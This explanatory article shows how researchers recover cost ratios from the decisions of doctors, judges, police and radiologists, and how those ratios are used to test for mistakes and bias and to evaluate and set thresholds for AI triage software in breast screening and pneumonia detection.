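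The untested high-risk patients did not fare well, which is evidence against the idea that doctors skipped their tests because of information the algorithm lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts whose staff tested more or less readily for reasons unrelated to the patients. High-risk patients did better on shifts that tested more, but low-risk patients did not. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

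No cost ratio can explain this pattern. A doctor who is very worried about missing a heart attack has a low threshold, and should test high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones. A doctor who worries more about needless tests might test neither group, but should not skip only the high-risk patients. Lowering the threshold reduces missed heart attacks but adds needless tests, and raising it does the opposite.

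An analyst who fitted a curve anyway would still get a ratio. Suppose doctors test 20% of patients whose risk is 1% and 40% of patients whose risk is 15%. A logistic curve in the logarithm of risk, like the one that fitted statin prescribing best, would put the 50% point at about 46%. The implied ratio is 1.2, which would suggest that the doctors consider a missed heart attack hardly worse than an unnecessary test. The doctors need not believe that. The 50% point is high because the curve is so flat, as it was at Stanford.

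Judges show a similar pattern when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In New York, the law during the period studied required them to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Here a false positive is the detention of someone who would have returned, and a false negative is the release of someone who does not. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and that more than half of those released failed to appear. Yet the same judges detained many people at far lower risk. In a simulation, an algorithm could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7% while detaining as many people as the judges did, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

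These simulations require an estimate of what the detained defendants would have done if released. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, describes how the researchers estimated this. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so the researchers used the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried several assumptions about what the judges had known.

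However, the comparison pools all the judges. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging the results of equally accurate people with different cut-offs can make them look worse than an algorithm. Finding out whether mistakes are to blame requires examining each judge separately.

### Is there any ratio that fits?

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) devised a way to detect mistakes without knowing a judge's values or what the judge learned in court. The test checks whether any cost ratio, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could have produced the decisions.

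Suppose a judge has accurate beliefs and a decision threshold t. She releases defendants only if their risk, given everything she knows, is at most t. In any group of defendants, then, the share of those she releases who fail to appear should be no more than t, apart from chance. She detains people only if their risk is at least t, so the share of them who would have failed to appear should be no less than t. The threshold must therefore lie above the failure rate of every released group and below the failure rate of every detained group. Here is an invented judge for whom that is impossible:

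| Group | Failure rate among those released | Failure rate among those detained, had they gone free |
|---|---|---|
| Low predicted risk | 8% | at most 25% |
| High predicted risk | 40% | at most 70% |

Each row is unremarkable by itself, but together they imply incompatible cost ratios. The released high-risk defendants imply a threshold of at least 40%, so a ratio of 1.5 or less, while the detained low-risk defendants imply a threshold of at most 25%, so a ratio of 3 or more. Whatever her ratio, the judge could do better by detaining more of the high-risk defendants and releasing more of the low-risk ones.

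Private information cannot justify this judge's decisions. She may have noticed in court that one low-risk defendant was likely to flee and that one high-risk defendant was reliable, and the test allows for any amount of such knowledge. But if she had used it well, the high-risk people she released would have turned out safer than the low-risk people she detained.

The test needs two assumptions. The first is that some recorded characteristics affect the risk but not how bad each error is. Without this assumption, the judge could have a ratio of 1.5 for one group and 3 for the other, and Rambachan proves that almost any decisions would then pass. In practice, the analyst chooses which characteristics, such as race or age, may change the ratio, and tests for contradictions only among defendants who share them.

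The second is an upper limit on the failure rate of detained defendants, which nobody observes. If all of them might have failed to appear, no judge could fail the test. Random assignment supplies the limit. Suppose that, in one risk group, lenient judges release 90% of defendants, and the released people who fail to appear make up 9% of the group. Even if the other 10% would all have failed to appear, the group's overall failure rate cannot exceed 19%. A stricter judge sees similar defendants and releases 60% of them, and those who then fail to appear make up 5% of the group. The people she detains who would have failed to appear can therefore make up at most 14% of the group. She detains 40% of the group, so the failure rate among those she detains is at most 14/40, or 35%. This calculation holds even if the lenient judges detained some people whom the stricter judge would release.

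### The results for 25 judges

The New York data cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 5,000 each. The analysis sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges had released. It then compared released defendants in the top half of the risk range with detained defendants in the bottom half.

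| What may change a judge's cost ratio | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

The correction accounts for the number of tests, since about one judge in 25 would fail by chance at the usual 5% level. The corrected counts are lower bounds, so at least 20% of these judges made decisions that no ratio could explain under the stated assumptions. More judges fail when the charge may affect the ratio, which is odd because the extra freedom should make the test easier to pass. This is probably because allowing this also changes how the analysis groups defendants by risk, and some groupings reveal contradictions better than others.

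Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, estimate what share of a judge's cases the contradictions affect. They examine the 12 judges who fail before the correction and let the ratio depend on race and age. Depending on the judge, an analyst would have to set aside groups containing 6% to 42% of the cases to make the remaining decisions consistent, with a median of 31%.

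For every judge who failed, the largest contradiction involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest levels of predicted risk. When the researchers tested only the middle levels, all of the judges passed. This may be partly because contradictions are harder to detect among defendants with similar risks. But where the data were informative, they also indicated that the judges underreacted to risk, behaving as if the safest and most dangerous defendants were more alike than they were.

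Rambachan illustrates underreaction with two groups whose true risks are 20% and 80%, and a judge who believes they are 33% and 67%. Suppose the judge considers the two errors equally bad, so she detains anyone whose risk she believes is above 50%, and she correctly adjusts her estimate for what she learns about each person in court. She doubles the odds for the low-risk group and halves them for the high-risk group, so she detains people in the first group when their true risk is above 33% and people in the second when it is above 67%. An analyst would infer a cost ratio of 2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, though her ratio is 1 for both.

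A judge who passes the test may still have mistaken beliefs, because the test can detect people who misjudge some groups relative to others, but not people who misjudge everyone to the same degree. The doctor who tripled every risk would pass, because her decisions match those of an accurate doctor with a different ratio. New York also changed its bail rules in 2019, and the judges' decisions may have changed since then.

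### Lower thresholds for some groups

A recovered threshold that differs between groups may be a sign of discrimination, and researchers have looked for such differences in police searches of cars. A false positive here is a search that finds nothing. If officers search Black drivers when the chance of finding drugs or weapons reaches 5%, but search white drivers only when it reaches 15%, they behave as if a false positive mattered less when the driver is Black.

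Comparing how often searches succeed is the simplest check, but it can mislead. A lower success rate for Black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker evidence, yet the rate can be lower even when officers use the same threshold for everybody. Suppose officers search anyone whose risk of carrying contraband is above 10%. If the average risk above that line is 40% among white drivers and 20% among Black drivers, searches of white drivers will succeed twice as often. The success rate is an average over everyone searched, while the threshold is the lowest risk at which officers would search someone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

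Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, proposed a threshold test to deal with this problem. They assume that officers' estimates of risk within each group follow a distribution of a particular shape. The share of drivers searched shows how much of the distribution lies above the threshold, and the success rate of the searches shows the average risk in that part. Together, they indicate where the threshold is. The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. Pierson and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, drew the same conclusion from nearly 100 million stops nationwide.

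*A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) adapts the approach to magistrates deciding whether to require cash bail. The model assumes that a magistrate weighs the chance that bail will bring the defendant back to court against the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. It estimates how much weight each magistrate gives to the second outcome.

As with the radiologists' cost ratios, the answer depends on the assumed shape of an unobserved distribution. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) notes that critics of earlier work on police searches objected to its restrictive assumptions about the unobserved characteristics of Black and white people. The paper tries to avoid this problem by estimating the misconduct rate of defendants at the margin of release, again using judges who differ in leniency. If judges apply the same threshold to both races, marginal Black and white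 defendants should have the same misconduct rate. In Miami and Philadelphia, marginal white defendants had the higher rate, so the judges had been stricter with Black defendants.

A lower recovered threshold for one group does not show why the decision-maker treats that group differently. One officer may care less about needless searches of Black drivers, while another may dislike all needless searches equally but overestimate the chance that Black drivers carry contraband. If the second officer searches at a believed risk of 15% and thinks the risk for Black drivers is three times what it is, the recovered thresholds are 15% for white drivers and 5% for Black drivers, as in the first example. The Miami and Philadelphia study found some evidence for mistaken beliefs, since inexperienced and part-time judges were the most biased. The harm to the people searched or detained is the same under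 either explanation, but accurate information could correct only the second officer.

### Could the judges be right after all?

The most common defence of experts who appear to misjudge risk is that they use information missing from the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) shows why this is a serious objection to simpler comparisons. If judges release people who seem reliable in court, the released defendants are safer than detained ones with the same record, and an algorithm trained only on released defendants will underestimate the risk posed by those detained. The paper adds an unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour.

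Rambachan's test already allows for such knowledge, but its conclusions depend on how well random assignment works. Defendants' characteristics did not differ noticeably between lenient and strict judges, except among young Black defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig also dropped the assumption of random assignment and instead assumed that the failure rate among detained defendants was at most a chosen multiple of the rate among released ones. Many judges still failed the test for a range of multiples.

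Other evidence also suggests that judges know useful things about some defendants. Rambachan simulated using an algorithm to replace the judges who had failed the test. The comparison used the worst outcome consistent with the data, because nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved. Replacing all of these judges' decisions brought no improvement, or did harm, when the policymaker's cost ratio was between about 1.25 and 3.3. Replacing only their decisions on the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than the judges at any ratio, and improved the result by up to 20%. The judges seem to have learned something useful in court about the defendants in the middle, even though they misjudged those at the extremes.

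Another defence is that the judge has a goal the analyst has not measured. Despite the law, a New York judge might have cared about new crimes as well as missed court dates, and so detained people who were likely to appear but also likely to reoffend. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore repeated the test, counting either a missed appearance or a new arrest as the outcome. At least 64% of the judges failed, more than before. When they allowed for judges weighting missed appearances, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately, at least 20% failed.

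Other goals are harder to test. A mother of small children may be likely to miss a court date because she has no childcare, and detaining her would also do more harm than detaining someone without children. A judge who releases her may have judged her risk accurately and used a lower cost ratio for good reason. If the record does not mention the children, the test will count her release as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that this problem arises only from circumstances that raise both the risk and the harm of detention, or lower both. They therefore describe a failed test as evidence against the joint claim that the judge's beliefs are accurate and that the analyst has correctly listed what affects the judge's values.

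*Triage Score* (2026) suggests that even the list of four outcomes may be too short. It concerns pretrial decisions with several options, including release without bail, low or high cash bail, and detention. It lets the value of a decision depend on what would have happened under the other options, so detaining someone who would have committed no crime on low bail can count as worse than detaining someone whom no milder measure would have stopped. Two judges who agree on the cost of every crime and every day in jail could still decide differently because one objects more strongly to using a harsher measure than necessary, an objection that a single cost ratio cannot express.

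The third difficulty, that outcomes are visible only for some cases, is often worse in medicine than in court. If a patient was never tested for a heart attack, there is little evidence of whether they had one unless they later return with a serious problem. Hospitals also seldom assign patients to doctors by a rota as strict as the one for New York's judges. Without that kind of variation, the data may not be enough to confirm mistakes or rule them out.

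### What the ratio still means when the test fails

If a doctor or judge fails the test, we no longer have good reason to interpret the recovered ratio as how much worse that person considers a missed case than a false alarm. The ratio still summarises their behaviour, so a hospital can use it to forecast demand for a drug or track changes in practice. But if their decisions show a flat or contradictory pattern, it is a poor guide to any individual decision.

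Rambachan's method can sometimes show how strongly a judge underreacts, but that is not enough to correct for her mistakes and recover her cost ratio. The judge who thought that risks of 20% and 80% were 33% and 67% had a ratio of 1. Rambachan also considers a judge who puts the same two groups at 43% and 75%, so she underreacts to the difference between them by the same amount but is more pessimistic about both. If her ratio is 0.67, she detains when she believes the risk is at least 60%. This corresponds to a true risk of 33% in the lower-risk group and 67% in the higher-risk group, the same as for the first judge. The two judges therefore make identical decisions, though the first considers a needless detention and a missed court date equally bad and the second considers the detention 1.5 times as bad.

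The data can support a list of possible pairs of values and beliefs. *Revealed Information* (2024) gives a method for finding which combinations of values and prior beliefs could explain a set of decisions, even if the analyst doesn't know how each case turned out. For a doctor whose recovered threshold is 10%, the list might include a ratio of 9 if her beliefs are accurate, 4.5 if she thinks the odds of disease are twice their true value, and 3 if she thinks they are three times their true value. Choosing between these requires evidence about what she believes.

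One way to get such evidence is to show doctors a calibrated risk and see whether they change their minds. In the statin experiment, doctors who saw the 70-year-old man's risk were much more likely to treat him, which suggests that many of those who didn't see it had misjudged it. A threshold recovered after doctors have seen accurate risks, and believed them, should reflect their values more closely than one recovered from their unaided decisions. But not all doctors will believe the figure. Kostopoulou's GPs mostly kept their original referral decisions after seeing an algorithm's estimate, and some may have trusted their own judgment more.

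## What do recall decisions in breast screening imply for AI that rules out normal scans?

In breast screening, researchers have inferred a cost ratio from radiologists' decisions and used it to judge AI triage. A screening programme invites healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If radiologists see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. A false positive is a woman they recall who does not have cancer, and a false negative is a woman with cancer whom they do not recall. Programmes track the recall rate (the share of women recalled) and the detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women screened).

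The Berlin company Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. European programmes nevertheless have two radiologists read every one. A rule-out device is software that removes the most clearly normal scans from the radiologists' queue and reports them as negative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that Vara received the first European approval for such a device in breast screening in September 2026, but that its main study tested the software in a different role. Much of the published evidence on rule-out devices comes from simulations on old scans, in which the software prevents some false alarms but causes some cancers to be missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

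### How the slope of the curve gives a ratio of 162

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, estimated their ratio from a large American trial that compared film with digital mammograms. Radiologists in studies of this kind rate how suspicious each scan looks. An analyst can treat every scan above a given rating as a recall and calculate the true and false positive rates, which give one point on an ROC curve. Repeating this for each rating gives several points to fit the curve through, whereas the pneumonia data gave only one for each radiologist.

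Abbey and colleagues assumed that radiologists were already operating at the best point on the curve. They measured the slope there and used the slope formula in reverse, dividing the odds against cancer by the slope to get the cost ratio, which they call the relative utility of screening. In the trial, 0.59% of women had cancer within a year, so the odds against cancer were about 168 to 1. The slope was close to 1, and the ratio came to 162.

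The corresponding decision threshold is 0.6%, almost exactly the prevalence. The Youden index implies a threshold equal to the prevalence, and Abbey and colleagues note that it would lead to similar assessments here.

They put the error in their estimate of 162 at 14%, a range of about 139 to 185. Their choice of method matters more, since the ratio ran from 66 to 227 depending on the rating scale, the type of curve, how much of the curve they fitted, and how long they waited for cancers to appear. They argue for one set of choices and say that 162 broadly agrees with earlier estimates made by other means. But an analyst who made different choices could get a ratio less than half as large.

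As in the ovarian cancer example, the ratio applies only to cases at the threshold. In an American sample described in AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*, radiologists recalled 213 of 3,468 women and found 20 cancers, or fewer than ten false alarms per cancer.

### Where Dutch radiologists operate

van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, collected ratings during ordinary screening work instead of in a laboratory. Their study, called ROCS, involved 21 Dutch radiologists in 2019. After reading each scan, the radiologist swiped across a coloured bar on a tablet, further to the right for greater suspicion, and past the middle only if they would recall the woman. The researchers then waited until 2024 to learn who had developed cancer within two years.

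The final data contain 40,829 readings, including 315 of women with cancer. There are more readings than women (32,980) or cancers (256) because some scans had two participating readers. Individual radiologists recommended recall in 2.26% of readings, and the programme recalled 2.33% of women after both readers had given their opinions.

The odds against cancer in these readings are about 129 to 1. A slope of 2 at the operating point would give a cost ratio of about 64, but the published results suggest a steeper slope. If radiologists flagged five more scans per 1,000, they would find 0.14 more cancers, or one for every 35 additional false alarms. If they flagged five fewer, they would miss 0.27 more cancers, or one for every 18 false alarms avoided. Anyone who considers the current operating point best must therefore have a cost ratio of about 18 to 35, which corresponds to a slope of about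 4 to 7 and a threshold of 3% to 5%.

The upper end of that range is very uncertain. When Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues planned *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (2022), they expected a standard deviation of up to 0.12 cancers per 1,000 for changes of up to one percentage point in recall. The final estimate is that flagging ten more scans per 1,000 would find 0.29 more cancers. If the standard deviation is 0.12, finding each extra cancer could mean anywhere from 18 to 180 false alarms.

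van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists work at a point that seems to optimise the trade-off, because a lower recall rate would lose many cancers and a higher one would gain few. They support this by showing that the curve bends sharply just below the current recall rate. But a bend cannot identify the best operating point by itself. For a programme with a cost ratio of 100, five more recalls per 1,000 would be well worth it, since 0.14 cancers would count for 14 false alarms and cost fewer than five. A programme with a ratio of 10 should recall fewer women. Sechopoulos and colleagues had named utility analysis, which uses a cost ratio, as a rigorous way to find the optimum. The 2026 paper does acknowledge that setting a range for recall is "a matter of policy".

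How the radiologists rated scans may also have exaggerated the bend. They had to decide carefully whether to recall each woman, but had little reason to rank the scans they dismissed. Careless ranking of those scans would flatten the curve just beyond the operating point, wherever that point was. An older Dutch experiment by Otten and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation, because its curve also levelled off at a recall rate between 2% and 3%, although Dutch radiologists at that time recalled only about 1% of women.

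### Why do American radiologists recall more women?

Recall rates differ much more between countries than detection rates do. The German figures below come from TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) and describe the comparison group in Vara's main study. In that group, two radiologists read each woman's scans without AI. The Norwegian figures come from a study by Larsen and colleagues, which provided data for a test of rule-out devices.

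| Setting | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (ROCS) | 2.3% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Norway | 3.2% | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Germany | 3.8% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| United States | 6.1% | 5.8 | 9.7 |

The American row is based on only 20 cancers, and the women in the four samples may differ in age, underlying risk and screening history. Even within Europe, recall rates at later screening visits ranged from 1.4% to 9.6% between 2013 and 2017, according to van der Waal and colleagues. American researchers also disagree on the best recall rate. One study put it at 12–14% and another at 7–9%, while a reply to the second put it at 3–4% for one American centre.

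Dutch history suggests that policy explains at least part of the gap between the ratio of 162 in the American trial and 18 to 35 in the Dutch study, so the gap may not mean that American radiologists care several times as much about missed cancers. In 2005, Otten and colleagues showed that Dutch radiologists could find many more cancers if they recalled slightly more women. The programme adopted a target of 2%, and by 2011 the recall rate had risen from about 1% to 2.14%. An analyst who measured the slope before and after would have found a higher cost ratio afterwards, though the likely cause was the new advice. The programme now aims for less than 2.5%, so the ratio inferred from ROCS partly reflects the judgement of the people who set that target.

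Screening is also organised differently. Dutch screening radiologists must read more than 3,000 scans a year and undergo regular evaluation, and a second radiologist reads every scan, whereas American radiologists usually read alone. As with the pneumonia radiologists, being less certain about who is ill can lead radiologists to recall more patients, even if they weigh missed cases against false alarms in the same way.

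Litigation could also contribute to the gap in recall rates. A woman is much more likely to sue a radiologist for missing her cancer than for recalling her unnecessarily. The evidence from American military hospitals shows that legal risk can make doctors do more. Legal risk also affects attitudes to AI. AuntMinnie's *C-MIMI*, a report from a conference on machine intelligence in medical imaging, describes a talk on a triage program that would spare radiologists from reading half of their mammograms. The speaker, a researcher named Yi, conceded that leaving those scans unread would not be advisable in the American health system at the time. None of this evidence shows how much of the gap comes from legal risk.

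A difference in circumstances could even justify a lower cost ratio for American radiologists than for Dutch ones. Many American women have a mammogram every year, while the Dutch programme invites women every two years, so an American radiologist who misses a cancer may have an earlier chance to find it.

### Using the recovered ratio to judge a device

*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed simulations in which researchers had applied AI to scans that radiologists had already read. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The simulations removed scans that the AI classified as negative from the queue and reused the radiologists' original decisions for the rest, assuming that they would have decided the same way with the device in place.

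A device can only cancel recalls under this assumption. It removes some false alarms and some cancers that radiologists had found, so specificity can only rise and sensitivity can only fall. These two figures alone therefore cannot show whether the device is an improvement. Fan and colleagues combine them into a score that rises with expected utility:

score = true positive rate − slope × false positive rate

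The slope is the odds against cancer divided by the recovered cost ratio. Two workflows with the same score are equally good. For programmes that do not know how many cancers they missed, an equivalent score uses only the detection and recall rates:

score = detection rate − recall rate / (1 + cost ratio)

Recalls must therefore find cancer at least as often as the decision threshold requires. With a ratio of 162, an extra 163 recalls are worthwhile if they find more than one cancer.

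For the American test, Fan and colleagues used a ratio of 162 and data from *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, by Yala and colleagues. At Yala's chosen cut-off, the device removed 19.3% of scans. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. The score rose from 0.850 to 0.851, and it was higher with the device in 72% of random resamples of the data. Fan and colleagues could not conclude that the improvement was significant.

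The test set held 26,540 scans and roughly 186 cancers, so the device avoided about 184 false alarms and lost about one cancer. That is an improvement for anyone who considers a missed cancer less than about 199 times as bad as a false alarm. A slightly different cut-off, which removed 20% of scans, lost about one more cancer and scored 0.847, worse than radiologists alone.

A device that removed 30% of scans would have lost about five cancers and avoided about 340 false alarms, so it would be an improvement only at ratios below about 71. At a ratio of 162, its score falls by about 2% (the paper's text gives 5%, but its listed scores do not support that). The device would be an improvement at 66, the lowest of Abbey's estimates, but at 227, the highest, even the device that lost one cancer would not be.

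Fan and colleagues calculated a separate ratio for their European test instead of using the American one. Abbey, Gallas and colleagues (2014) had warned in *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* that prevalence and the weighing of outcomes may differ in other countries. Fan and colleagues measured the slope of the curve from Otten's experiment at a recall rate of 3.2% and obtained a ratio of 111. They applied this to Larsen's simulation of 122,969 Norwegian scans, which had the same recall rate. The break-even ratio in the table is the highest cost ratio at which the device would be an improvement.

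The ratio is a range in two rows because the paper rounds its rates.

| Scans removed | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Break-even ratio | Fall in score at a ratio of 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 6.1 | – | – |
| 30% | 2.6% | 6.0 | 40–60 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 5.8 | 36–40 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 5.3 | 24 | 11% |

At a ratio of 111, all three versions make screening worse, and even the mildest beat the existing workflow in fewer than 1% of resamples. But that ratio combines a Norwegian recall rate with a Dutch curve from a laboratory study of film mammograms. The ROCS curve, which appeared three years later, gives a ratio of about 32 at a recall rate near 3%. At that ratio, removing 30% or 50% of the scans would improve screening, but removing 70% would not. Given the uncertainty in ROCS, the two Dutch estimates do not clearly contradict each other, even though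 they lead to opposite conclusions about removing 30% or 50% of scans.

Better software could also change the result. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a newer simulation on 30,724 Norwegian examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. AI triage cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with about 13% missed in Larsen's data. If the newer system also avoided as many false alarms as Larsen's device, its break-even ratio would be nearly 120 instead of 24, so it would narrowly pass at a ratio of 111.

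### How much is a radiologist's time worth?

The score that Fan and colleagues use does not count the time radiologists save, which is the main reason to buy a rule-out device. They suggest that a large cut in reading might justify a small fall in the score, but do not say how large the cut would need to be.

By their figures, at a ratio of 111, removing 30% of the Norwegian scans does as much net harm as about 10 false alarms per 1,000 women and spares radiologists 300 scans. This is worthwhile if sparing 30 scans justifies at least one false alarm. Removing 50% is worthwhile if sparing 26 scans does. Going from 50% to 70% spares another 200 scans but adds harm equal to about 50 false alarms, or one for every four scans. A programme could therefore reasonably choose to remove 50% of scans but not 70%.

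*Triage with AI* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Bernstein and colleagues, starts from workload instead. Its framework compares the share of scans that radiologists no longer read with the number of cancers among those scans. The researchers scored the same 114,229 mammograms with Mirai, an open-source AI model, and reported results for two cut-offs.

| Cut-off on the AI score | Scans removed | Cancers among them | Cancers radiologists would have found | Net loss if radiologists improve |
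|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 121 |

The last column assumes that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they would otherwise miss in the remaining scans. The researchers chose the lower cut-off because, on this assumption, it would not increase the total number of missed cancers. The 30% is hypothetical, and if radiologists did not improve, the same cut-off would lead to 30 more missed cancers.

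This framework doesn't require inferring a ratio from expert decisions, but choosing between its cut-offs still implies one. Moving from the lower to the higher cut-off saves radiologists from reading about 44,600 more scans but misses 111 more cancers that they would have found, or about 400 scans per cancer. A practice that stays at the lower cut-off behaves as if a missed cancer were worse than reading 400 scans. The figure of 131 in the first section is lower because it counts every cancer in the scans the software removes, not only those radiologists would have found, and because it applies only to the last scans removed at the higher cut-off.

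The ratio of 162 cannot settle this choice, because it compares a missed cancer with a needless recall. When software decides whether a radiologist should read a scan, its false positive is a needless reading, which does far less harm. The framework also does not count the recalls that the device prevents. A full assessment would weigh both explicitly, whereas fixing the sensitivity leaves their weights unstated. The device in *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, uses a cut-off that keeps sensitivity at 99%, or alternatively 97%, in validation data. Choosing between those targets means deciding whether the reading time saved and false alarms avoided would justify missing two more cancers in every hundred.

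### Judging AI by the practice it would change

Abbey and colleagues obtained their ratio by assuming that radiologists already work at the best point on their curve. Fan and colleagues then used that ratio to compare a new workflow with those radiologists. Because of that assumption, any other point on the same curve gets a lower score, so a device that only made radiologists stricter or more lenient could never pass.

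This is a serious problem if current practice is mistaken. Suppose that fear of lawsuits makes American radiologists act on a ratio of 162, when the harm to patients justifies only 80. A device that avoids 100 false alarms for each cancer it loses would benefit patients but fail the test. If radiologists instead recalled too few women, the recovered ratio would be too low, and devices that lose too many cancers would pass.

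The test can still be informative about a device, because AI can pass by cancelling false alarms that radiologists could not tell apart from cancers, which moves the whole workflow above their old curve. A pass then means that the device serves the priorities implied by current practice, which is useful to a programme that is satisfied with its recall rate and wants to save work. A programme that doubts its recall rate needs a ratio from elsewhere, but the ratios from the surveys of women's preferences described earlier range from about ten to several thousand. *Quantifying performance thresholds for recommending screening mammography* (Narayan, Elkin and Lehman, 2018) instead analyses the preferences revealed by American screening guidelines. This replaces the assumption that radiologists choose well with a similar assumption about the people who write guidelines.

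Fan and colleagues also describe a test that needs no cost ratio. If recalls and all-clears both become more reliable, the new workflow lies on a higher ROC curve, regardless of the relative cost of the two errors. In the American data, the device did not pass because recalls became more reliable but all-clears became slightly less reliable. The test is hard to apply because programmes seldom learn whether the women they do not recall have cancer.

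Another difficulty is that the simulation assumes radiologists will not change their behaviour. Cancer is more common among the scans that remain after software removes the most normal ones, and Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to adjust their cut-offs accordingly. They therefore regard the simulated score as a lower bound. This is reasonable if radiologists adjust in the right direction, but not if they come to rely on the software and look less carefully.

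The cost ratio may change too. If a device frees radiologists to see recalled women sooner, a false alarm means a shorter period of worry, and a higher ratio becomes appropriate. Fan and colleagues add that a single ratio ignores differences between women, such as breast density and underlying risk. Van der Waal and colleagues say the Dutch programme would have to reassess its balance if it introduced AI triage. TechRepublic reports that Vara's device comes with a system that tracks each clinic's operating point, recall rate and detection rate, and can return all scans to radiologists if safety measures leave their preset limits. The system can detect a change from the expected trade-off, but someone has to decide whether that trade-off was right. Recovering a new ratio after the device has been in use would not show whether it was right, because the calculation assumes that the new operating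 point is the best one.

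## How is a recovered cost ratio turned into a threshold for an AI system?

Suppose a hospital buys software that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, and wants it to weigh errors as the American veterans' radiologists did, with their average cost ratio of 6.71. The decision threshold is 1/(1 + 6.71), so the hospital should act when a patient's risk is at least 13%. This threshold applies to the patient's true risk and to the decision those radiologists were making. The cut-off on the software's scores will differ if the scores are not true risks, if the hospital has a smaller share of sick patients than the one where the developers tested the software, or if a high score leads to something other than treatment.

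### Scores that are not true risks

The hospital can run the software on past X-rays and count how many patients at each score had pneumonia. If the scores are twice the true risk, 13 in 100 patients with a score of 26% had it, so 26% is the right cut-off. Leaving the cut-off at 13% would mean treating patients whose risk is only 6.5%, as if a missed case were 14 times as bad as a needless treatment.

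Choosing the best cut-off for a miscalibrated model leads to the same decisions as recalibrating its scores and then applying the threshold formula, as Flores and colleagues note in their critique of common evaluation measures. Recalibrating is safer if doctors or patients will see the scores. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks men equally well, so the area under its ROC curve doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and turn down a biopsy.

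Recalibration can stop working when the equipment or the patients change. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, recalibrated the scores of a program that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from the light sensor in a wearable device, then added random noise to the signals. At a cut-off of 50%, the false positive rate rose from 4% to 39%. A hospital therefore needs to check calibration on its own machines, and again when it replaces them.

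### Fewer sick patients

Now suppose that the scores were accurate at the hospital where the developers tested the software, where 10% of patients had pneumonia, but that only 5% have it at the new hospital. The same X-ray then indicates a lower risk. To find out how much lower, write L for the X-ray's likelihood ratio, the number that converts the group's odds of disease into the patient's:

odds at the old hospital = (10/90) × L = L/9

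odds at the new hospital = (5/95) × L = L/19

The odds at the new hospital are therefore 9/19 of the odds the software reports. The hospital should act when the true odds reach 1/6.71, or 0.149. At that point the software reports odds of 0.149 × 19/9, or 0.315, which is a probability of 0.315/1.315, or 24%. If the hospital kept the 13% cut-off, it would treat patients whose true risk was as low as 6.6%.

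The correction can be much larger. Flores and colleagues note in their paper on clinical priorities that developers often train medical models on more balanced groups of patients than those the model is later used on. If half of the patients in the training data had pneumonia, the cut-off at the new hospital would be 74%. Calibration and prevalence errors can also occur together. The cut-off on true risk at the old hospital would be 24%, so if the software's scores there were already twice the true risk, the new hospital would need a cut-off of 48%.

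The derivation uses the same L for both hospitals, so it assumes only the prevalence changes. X-rays of patients with pneumonia must look the same in both places, and X-rays of patients without it must too. The assumption would fail if the new hospital's patients came in earlier, with fainter signs of disease, or if more of them had old scars that resemble pneumonia.

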